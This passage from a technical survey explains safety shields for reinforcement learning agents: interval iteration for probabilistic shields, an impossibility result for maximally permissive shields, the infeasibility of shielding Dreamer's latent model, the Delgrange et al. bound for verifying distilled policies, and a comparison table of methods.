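$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

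The usual algorithm, value iteration, starts with 0 for every safe state and applies the equation repeatedly. On the five-square belt, the first round raises square 5 to 1, the second raises square 4, and so on. After four rounds, square 1 is still at 0, so stopping then would classify the start of the belt as perfectly safe. The method therefore uses interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound on $\beta$, and builds the shield from that bound. Any remaining error then makes the shield too strict instead of unsafe.

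If the upper bound at the initial state is at most the tolerated risk $p$, the probability of a violation in an episode stays at or below $p$ for every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and safety level. This also holds during training, but the limit applies to each episode, so with $p=1\%$ the agent may still commit violations in about 10 of every 1,000 training episodes.

The method needs exact probabilities only for the transitions that matter for safety, and it does not need the reward. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which has more than 100,000 states even without the dots. The shielded agents respected the limit throughout training in every test environment. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when the safe route was a long detour. The shield by Brorholt and colleagues learns the probabilities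 from data and needs only a list of the possible transitions.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield for probabilistic safety can't always be both safe and maximally permissive, because it can't observe what the agent would have done in situations that didn't occur. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that is certain to cause a violation, and the tolerated risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in a violation. When the agent is in the left room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the right one. Permitting the bad exit in both rooms is therefore unsafe, while forbidding it in either room blocks a policy that meets the limit. Such environments exist for every tolerated risk strictly between 0 and 1. If the tolerated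 risk is zero, the conflict disappears, and a classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

Safety levels avoid the conflict because the agent has to commit to a division of its risk before the coin toss, for instance 100% for the left room and 0% for the right.

The two rooms also show why updating a shield during use can be dangerous. Heck and colleagues construct a shield that begins with only the safest actions and adds others as the agent proposes them, provided that the worst case stays within the limit. This shield remains safe if it updates between episodes, but if it updates at every step, it can approve the bad exit in whichever room the agent enters. The agent then commits a violation every time, even though each updated shield would have been safe if used from the start. Latent shields also change during training, and the published analysis of AMBS treats each decision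 separately, so it does not rule out a similar effect.

### Why Dreamer's world model is out of reach

Since a latent shield already has a learned model, one might try to run the deletion algorithm on that. The number of states makes this impossible. In a common configuration of Dreamer, the random part of the latent state consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each, which gives

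$$32^{32}=2^{160}\approx1.5\times10^{48}$$

combinations. Koenighofer and colleagues put the limit of current shielding methods at billions of states, so this is about $10^{39}$ times too many.

The deterministic part of the latent state is a vector of real numbers, so in principle it can take infinitely many values. The first latent shield used a vector of 200 numbers. Recording only whether each number was high or low would still give $2^{200}$, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, combinations.

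The full Pac-Man model has even more than $10^{48}$ states, so size alone does not rule out computing a shield. Jansen and colleagues could shrink that model because they knew that the dots were irrelevant to safety. No one knows which of Dreamer's 32 variables, if any, a shield could ignore in every situation. Many combinations of their values may never occur, but finding out which ones do would require searching the model.

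A worst-case analysis would also fail because the uniform randomness in DreamerV3's latent variables gives each of a variable's 32 values a probability of at least 0.03%. Any combination of values can therefore follow any other, although the least likely ones have a probability of only about $10^{-112}$. The deletion algorithm counts all of them as possible, however unlikely they are. If the violation predictor classifies at least one combination after every action as a violation, the algorithm deletes every state. A shield would have to use the probabilities instead, and would still have to handle the enormous number of states.

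Even if a computer could complete the calculation, the result would describe the world model and not the environment. The invariance proof requires a sound abstraction, meaning one that covers every real transition, and Dreamer's training does not ensure that the world model does.

### Learned models small enough to check

A smaller model can be learned specifically for verification. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, do this for a policy that has already finished training:

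1. **Record the policy.** Run it in the real environment and store the states, actions, rewards and safety labels.
2. **Learn a finite model.** Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on these recordings. It produces a map $\phi$ from real states to a finite set of latent states, a finite set of latent actions, a map from those back to real actions, and the transition probabilities between latent states.
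3. **Distil the policy.** Learn a simplified version of the policy that reads latent states and chooses latent actions.
4. **Check the result.** Use a model checker to compute how likely the simplified policy is to cause a violation in the finite model, and bound the difference between the model and reality.

A 20-bit latent state, for example, has about a million possible values, similar to the size of the models in the Pac-Man study.

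The bound uses two measures of error called local losses. Let $\xi$ be the long-run distribution of the states that the simplified policy visits and the latent actions that it takes there. With a bar for quantities in the finite model, the losses are

$$L_R=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\,\big|R(s,\bar a)-\bar R(\phi(s),\bar a)\big|$$

$$L_P=\mathbb{E}_{(s,\bar a)\sim\xi}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a),\ \bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),\bar a)\big)$$

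$L_R$ is the average error in the reward. $L_P$ is the average total variation distance between the finite model's distribution over the next latent state and the distribution obtained by taking the action in the real environment and encoding the result. "Local" means that the average covers only situations this policy visits. An agent can therefore estimate the losses from recorded runs, and Delgrange and colleagues give methods to do this with a stated confidence. A global loss, which takes the largest error over all possible states, would support stronger conclusions, but it is often impossible to measure.

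For safety, only $L_P$ matters. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted risk of a violation, which is 1 in an unsafe state and $\gamma$ times the expected risk at the next state otherwise. Let $\bar V$ be the same quantity in the finite model, and let $D$ be the average difference between $V(s)$ and $\bar V(\phi(s))$ under $\xi$. In an unsafe state both values are 1, because Delgrange and colleagues require $\phi$ to preserve the safety labels. In a safe state, the difference has two possible causes:

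- $V$ and $\bar V$ may disagree about the next state. Since $\xi$ is the long-run distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so this adds at most $\gamma D$ on average.
- The finite model may predict the wrong next state. Since the risks lie between 0 and 1, this adds at most $\gamma L_P$ on average.

Together these give $D\le\gamma D+\gamma L_P$, and therefore

$$D\le\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

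The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the same role as the number of steps $n$ in the bound for latent shields. With $L_P=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the average error in the risk is at most 0.099, the same as for 99 steps with an error of 0.001 each. With $\gamma=0.997$ the bound is about 0.33, and with $\gamma=0.999$ it is almost 1, which is uninformative. A lower discount factor gives a tighter bound but reduces the weight of later violations. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps has a discounted risk of only 0.37.

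The bound also applies to the model's average error. This average can be 0.1 if the model is exactly right in the states where the policy spends 90% of its time and completely wrong in the rest. Dangerous situations contribute little to the average if they are rare.

Most importantly for shielding, the guarantee applies only to the policy that produced $\xi$. Suppose a well-trained robot never steps onto the conveyor belt. The belt then has no weight in $\xi$, so $L_P$ can be exactly zero even if the finite model treats the belt as ordinary floor. The model correctly predicts that this robot is safe, but a shield computed from it would let another robot, or the same robot after further training, step onto the belt. A shield that overrides actions also changes which states the agent visits, so the measured losses would no longer apply.

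Delgrange and colleagues describe their work as complementary to shielding, because it verifies a policy after training instead of protecting an agent while it explores. It could check a finished task policy before deployment, but it would not prevent violations during the original training.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main approaches. For probabilistic shields, it covers the version that limits total risk. The figures for latent shields are for AMBS on Atari unless stated otherwise.

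| Method | Required knowledge | Time span | Guarantee | Violations in training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator look-ahead | Exact simulator, available at every decision | 5 steps in the main Atari tests | A violation-free path exists, if the simulator is deterministic | None on the grid worlds, some in the car task | Atari games, up to about 2 million simulated steps per decision |
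| Latent shield | Safety label for every real step | 15 imagined steps, extended to 30 by critics | Bound on the error in the estimated risk, if the world model is nearly exact | Thousands in most experiments | Atari games and simulated robots, from images |
| Latent safety filter | Recordings that include failures, with labels | Unlimited in principle, discounted in practice | None for the trained networks | Staged in advance for the recordings; not tested on agents that are still learning | Real robot arms with cameras |
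| Finite learned model | A trained policy and recordings of its behaviour | Discounted, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps | Bound on the average error, for that policy only | Not prevented | Continuous environments, compressed to finitely many states |
| Probabilistic shield | Exact probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions | Whole episode | Total risk at most $p$, if the probabilities are correct | At most a share $p$ of episodes on average | About 100,000 states |
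| Classical shield | Every possible safety-relevant transition, and the current abstract state | Unlimited | No violation ever, if the abstraction is sound | None, if the abstraction is sound | Up to billions of states |
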